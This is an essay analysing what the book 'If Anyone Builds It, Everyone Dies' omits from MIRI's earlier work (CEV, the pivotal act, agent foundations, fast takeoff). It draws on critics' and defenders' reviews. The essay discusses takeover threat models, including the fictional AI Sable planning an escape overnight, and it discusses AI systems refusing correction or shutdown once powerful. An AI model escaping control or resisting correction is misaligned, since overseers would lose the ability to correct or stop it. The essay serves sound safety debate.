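People can campaign for the halt without having heard of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) or Löb's theorem, and most readers of the book probably haven't heard of either. Whether they are missing anything important depends on what each older idea was for. Friendly AI was a project, CEV was a goal for the machine that the project would build, the pivotal act was a use of power, and agent foundations was a body of mathematics.

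| Idea | Does the book's conclusion need it? | Likely effect on general readers | Present view at MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Friendly AI | No, only the claim that nobody can do it now | Doubts about the authors, or respect for people who have tried | Possible one day, for enhanced researchers |
| CEV | No | An argument about whose values count | The authors' own attempt at an answer, to set aside for now |
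| Pivotal act | Only its purpose, which governments take over | Alarm, especially among foreign governments | Desirable if AI were easy to control, which MIRI doubts |
| Agent foundations | Not for the danger, but partly for the authors' confidence | Too technical in full, though the button puzzle is easy to explain | Little hope, though some work on corrigibility continues |

The column on readers is guesswork, since nobody seems to have tried these ideas out on the book's audience.

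### A danger that did not depend on the remedies

In his 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky compared building a Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species", and listed several ways programmers could do the latter. They could try one design after another, keep a few things that worked without understanding why, and combine them into a machine that improves itself. They could use directed evolution, or some other process that lets the machine's goal drift. They could keep the goal perfectly stable but misunderstand what it would make the machine do. Or they could make up for their ignorance with computing power, which was getting cheaper.

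None of these routes involves CEV, and two of them, trial and error and sheer computing power, describe fairly well how companies now train language models. The flaw Thomas Cederborg found in one version of CEV therefore does not weaken the book's warning. It may even support the warning a little, because it shows how long a bad goal can look good to careful people.

The book's argument needs part of the reasoning behind the pivotal act, which is that any careless project could kill everyone, so somebody must stop them all. It doesn't need the plan to use an AI to stop them. But readers may well think of that plan themselves and ask why a careful company shouldn't build a limited, obedient AI to shut the other projects down. MIRI's answer is that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI obedient. This is a claim about corrigibility, which the authors left to the supplement.

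Whether the argument needs the mathematics is the hardest question to settle. No theorem from agent foundations shows that a trained neural network will be dangerous, so the danger doesn't depend on the mathematics, but the authors' confidence may. Raemon, who posted *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* on LessWrong, says many people object that nobody could be so sure, on this kind of evidence, about something that has never happened. He thinks such confidence can be justified, but that people are basically right to resist it until someone addresses the objection directly. A sentence in an earlier draft of the supplement did address it by calling the authors' intuitions from work on corrigibility "the real reason" for their confidence, in Raemon's paraphrase.

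Those intuitions deserve some weight. If talented people fail at a simplified version of a problem, the full problem is probably hard too. But the toy problem assumed an ideal agent that maximises a score, and trained networks may not behave like one. Outsiders also can't check these intuitions. Without this research, there is still a case for treating superintelligence as an extreme danger, but the near-certainty in the book's title is much harder to justify, and may be hard to justify even with the research.

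### What the authors and their colleagues have said

In the supplement, MIRI gives the authors' explanation that the book had to stand alone and did not need the omitted ideas. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, supports this account in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He says that the authors spend little time defending the parts of their worldview that aren't central to the thesis, and that this is why the book is so short and straightforward compared with Yudkowsky's other work.

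Some readers wanted a simple, clear version of the case. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* complains that Yudkowsky's thoughts on AI are scattered through more than a million words of blog posts, and that other people's discussions of them are often technical. The reviewer mostly found the simpler version they were looking for in the book.

The authors simplified the book's vocabulary as well as its contents. John David Pressman, who has followed these debates for years, noticed that neither "paperclip" nor "utility function" appears in it. A paperclip maximiser was MIRI's stock example of a superintelligence with a worthless goal. The book still contains the arguments people used to make with those words, so a missing term does not always mean that the idea was left out.

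Lack of space explains why the authors left things out, but not why they left out these ideas. *Book Review*, from the AI news site Transformer, counts 233 pages in the book without the references, and finds that five of them explain how nuclear reactors work and what went wrong at Chernobyl. The puzzle of the shutdown button is no harder to follow than how a reactor works and would have taken less space, so the authors must have thought Chernobyl would strengthen their case more.

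They give a more specific reason for omitting CEV in the supplement, where they say that arguing about the best goal changes nothing while nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal. In a conversation that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky said something similar about a related idea, the "Fragility of Value" thesis. This is his older argument that an AI could ruin the future by having most human values but lacking one or two. He said the book doesn't press this argument because today's methods are too poor to produce an AI so close to success, such as one that cared about love, happiness and fun but not about music or freedom. He expects a cruder failure, in which training might get a few values roughly right in familiar situations, but an AI that pursued them as far as it could in new situations would produce results very different from what its makers had hoped.

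This reason would be weaker if goals became easier to instil, and Pressman thinks that has partly happened. In his view, language models already contain a usable model of human value judgments, and developers can make an AI act on it. He does not think this solves alignment, because an ordinary human perspective isn't good enough to judge a superintelligence's plans. Somebody would have to extend human values to situations that no human has ever judged. That is close to the problem CEV was meant to solve, so if Pressman is right, the authors have set aside a question that will soon matter again. They would probably dispute that goals have become easier to instil, since an AI can know what people approve of without caring about it, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001.

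The authors may also have left out the older ideas because those ideas address a problem they no longer expect anyone to solve in time. There is plenty of evidence that they lost hope, but the link to the book's contents is an inference. MIRI (2025) told donors that technical research had been its main focus only until about 2022. On its website, MIRI says the alignment problem "is not on track to be solved" before companies build such systems.

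MIRI's 2024 strategy cannot be the only reason the ideas were left out, because MIRI had little hope of solving alignment left by then. Soares had written in 2020 that MIRI's newer research programme had largely failed, and Kraus quotes Yudkowsky's post of April 2022, in which he wrote that it was "obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". The new strategy probably did shape the format of a short book with a long supplement.

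The authors' loss of hope explains why they don't recommend the old research, but it doesn't explain well why they left out its history, since two decades of mostly unsuccessful work on alignment are evidence for their thesis. Not everyone at MIRI has given up. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025, Harms largely agreed with the book's thesis and described his own proposal, "Corrigibility as a Singular Target". Other goals give an AI reasons to resist shutdown, so he would make corrigibility its only goal. He said that essentially no experiments had followed, and invited people who wanted to run some to contact him.

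The last explanation is that talk of one group acting on the world's behalf would undercut an appeal for a treaty. This is pure inference, since neither the authors nor MIRI's staff seem to have said it, but the motive would make sense. A Chinese official asked to admit inspectors under the treaty might hesitate on learning that its proposers had once hoped a single project would disable everybody else's computers. The nearest thing to evidence is the authors' remark about CEV that discussing what to do with a superintelligence encourages people to race for it.

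But the authors did little to make the rest of their policy sound reassuring. They write openly about bombing data centres that break the rules, and Transformer complains that they chose the most shocking way to describe their proposals. The blogger Scott Alexander, who recommends the book, also wishes they had put less emphasis on military strikes. The authors' loss of hope in aligning even a limited AI is enough to explain why they don't propose a pivotal act. The treaty may have been another reason, but nothing they have said requires that explanation.

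Alexander also recalls that, when he was helping to give out grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than a better-connected group. MIRI answered that it had moral clarity. An institute that sees moral clarity as its advantage has a reason to make one plain demand and keep quiet about the plans it tried before.

### Fast takeoff is a different omission

Collier's broadest complaint is that the book is a step backwards and that its authors don't revise their beliefs. One of her chief examples is fast takeoff, the sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, which she thinks the book depends on but hardly defends. Unlike Friendly AI and the pivotal act, which are remedies, fast takeoff is a premise about the danger.

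The two omissions are historically connected. Both remedies depended on the first successful project gaining a decisive lead, and fast takeoff was the main reason to expect one. The case for a halt requires only that some AI will eventually be powerful enough to defeat humanity. In this respect the book relies less on fast takeoff than MIRI's old plans did, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's statement that his arguments don't depend on it.

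Harms defends that statement in detail. He says the authors deliberately wrote a story in which the AI, Sable, cannot improve itself much until after it has taken over. They also write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the right day to strike. Harms also addresses the claim that humanity gets only one try, comparing superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have noticed late. Engineers' existing knowledge of spacecraft is useful, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid because a failure would kill everyone. In the same way, researchers can learn from weaker AIs but still face one decisive test.

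Collier replied in the comments under his post that she had put her claim too strongly. She no longer said that the book's argument requires an intelligence explosion, but she still thought it requires a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. Her main objection was to the authors' certainty. She would have accepted a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

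She also doubted that there is some level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to conquer the world. Biologists had told her that the engineering in such stories would need many rounds of slow experiments. AIs might therefore outperform human experts for a long time without being able to defeat humanity, and what happened during that time would depend on how people responded.

Harms, a MIRI researcher who had set out to defend the book, conceded that it does not show extinction to be certain. He said he would raise an eyebrow at anyone who started without Yudkowsky's level of confidence and gained it from reading the book. He hopes the book will persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and that the danger is worth acting on, which Collier already believes.

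The story of Sable supports each of them on a different point. As Harms says, it contains no runaway self-improvement before the takeover. But Sable's makers let it think for sixteen hours overnight using a new technique, and by morning it has a workable plan to escape. Alexander thinks the technique is an extra assumption that conveniently produces the sudden change the authors expect and more moderate researchers don't. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answers that the authors based the overnight run on the performance of o3, an OpenAI model, and that the field regularly advances by steps of that size. If so, the step is realistic, but a single story cannot show that developers would fail to notice what the new technique had produced.

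Another commenter on Harms's post questioned whether there would ever be one decisive machine. He imagined people gradually learning to engineer more capable humans, who would slowly take over companies and governments without anyone ever building "the superhuman" who seized power. If AI develops this way, developers can release imperfect systems, see how they fail and correct the next ones. Someone replied that people could lose control long before the AIs formally had it. As an example, he cited an argument made on the same page against banning AI development, that more than a tenth of the value of the S&P 500 share index now depended on AI. He didn't think investors had depended on it nearly as much five years earlier. His reply shows that gradual change can make stopping harder, though it doesn't establish that everyone would die.

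Collier and Harms also disagree about what Yudkowsky used to believe. According to Collier, he argued in 2006 that an AI's values would change suddenly during takeoff, so it hardly mattered how anyone had built it. Harms remembers no such argument, and recalls the problem as being that nobody knew how to write down the right values or specify a process that would find them. Yudkowsky's 2004 list of ways to wipe out humanity includes both a goal that drifts and a stable goal that is wrong. The same general worry has therefore persisted through a complete change in how people build AI. Collier takes this as a sign that the authors don't learn from evidence. It could also mean that the worry never depended on the details of how AI is built. In that case, the details of today's systems support it less than the book suggests.

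### Where the missing material would have helped

The philosopher William MacAskill, who had earlier criticised functional decision theory, considers AI takeover an enormously important risk and puts its probability at roughly 1 to 10 per cent. He had hoped the book would contain the strongest version of its authors' arguments, but found them worse than he expected. He thinks the book skips the most important period, when AI systems are around human level. He suggests that people might learn to align or control a system slightly below that level, use it to help with the next one, and so on. He asks how anyone can be confident that all such work would not be enough.

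In reply, Bensinger described a ruler who gives a general only one new soldier a day, so that the general can never suddenly become strong enough for a coup. The army eventually becomes large enough anyway, and tests done while a coup would have failed reveal little about how the general will act once one could succeed. The comparison shows why gradual progress doesn't remove the decisive moment, but it leaves out what the ruler might learn about the general in the meantime, which MacAskill is relying on.

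MIRI has a better answer in the research that the book leaves out. In the supplement's discussion of corrigibility, MIRI accepts that even in the most optimistic case, developers would not get an AI's goals exactly right at first. They would have to keep improving its preferences, so that at each level of ability it was aligned enough not to cause a catastrophe. This is almost the path MacAskill describes. It works only if the AI lets its developers change its goals, and MIRI's researchers spent years failing to describe an agent that would do so. Anyone who hopes to proceed step by step therefore has to explain why real systems would accept correction once they are powerful enough to refuse it.

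The book's own reply is thinner. The authors say that AI systems could help researchers see what is wrong inside a model, but that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They add that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would be too dangerous to trust. In his 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky explained in much more depth why he thought alignment research was an especially dangerous job to give an AI. This omission weakens the book most, because it leaves the authors with a poor reply to critics who already take the danger seriously.

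Restoring the omitted research would leave much of the case unsettled. Kraus identifies three questions the authors do not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. MIRI's work on corrigibility is relevant to the first. CEV, decision theory and the theory of self-trust have little bearing on the other two, which depend on biology, computer security and politics. Kraus thinks it was premature for Yudkowsky to tell a journalist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI.

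Other reviewers wanted different additions. Transformer's reviewer wanted to know why the authors consider other policies inadequate. Alexander accepted that the major powers could enforce a treaty if they all wanted one, but he wanted more on how to get them to want it. Both complaints are about the proposed halt, and including MIRI's mathematics or its older plans would not address them.

MacAskill thinks that presenting a halt as the only remedy can drive away potential supporters. He once failed to persuade someone who could have doubled the philanthropic money going into AI safety, because this person thought AI safety meant stopping AI development and found that idea absurd. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* was a big part of the reason. This is one anecdote, and other people have surely come to care about AI safety because of Yudkowsky's bluntness. But MIRI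 would have to weigh the loss of such supporters against the benefit of a clear message.

Collier advises people who want to understand Yudkowsky's view to skip the book and read his old blog posts. Pressman would like MIRI to tidy up and promote its older writing, including the articles on Arbital, which he thinks hardly anyone has read. The supplement partly does this, but it leaves out much of the work Pressman has in mind.

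### What readers learn about MIRI's past

It is public knowledge that Yudkowsky once wanted to build a superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges its original purpose on its website, and Collier and Transformer mention it in their reviews. Transformer also describes Yudkowsky's influence on the companies he now wants to stop. Greg Brockman was an avid reader of his before co-founding OpenAI, and Sam Altman, its CEO, once said that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else.

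After Yudkowsky recognised the danger, he still hoped for years that MIRI, or people close to it, would build the machine themselves. This part of the history is harder to find. In its 2025 message to donors, MIRI describes its research as an attempt "to make it possible to build such AIs without catastrophic outcomes", and does not say who would have built them. That wording fits the MIRI of 2017 better than the MIRI of the 2000s. The supplement mentions the workshops and explains the old name of the alignment problem, but only in passages about research. The printed book seems to contain even less about the institute's past. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai remarked that the plan had been common knowledge on LessWrong only twelve years earlier, and that he now needed hard-to-find evidence to establish that it had existed.

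None of this is deceptive, since MIRI has left the old documents online and its account of its research is accurate as far as it goes. Readers don't need the history to judge whether engineers understand what training produces. It matters more when the authors ask people to trust their judgment, above all on how hard alignment is. Their pessimism is more credible because they gave up a project to which they had devoted much of their careers. But the history also hurts their credibility, because Yudkowsky once believed that a small group might safely build superintelligence, mostly in private, and now says nobody on Earth should attempt it.

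The book compares AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them more money, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows where it is. MIRI's founders once wanted to build a superintelligence themselves because they thought someone would build one anyway, and it had better be people who understood the danger. Some of the companies' leaders now give much the same reason. Few people are better placed than Yudkowsky to explain why that reasoning is tempting and what made him give it up. A page on this would have embarrassed the authors a little, but it would have given readers a good reason to distrust the next careful group that offers to build superintelligence first.
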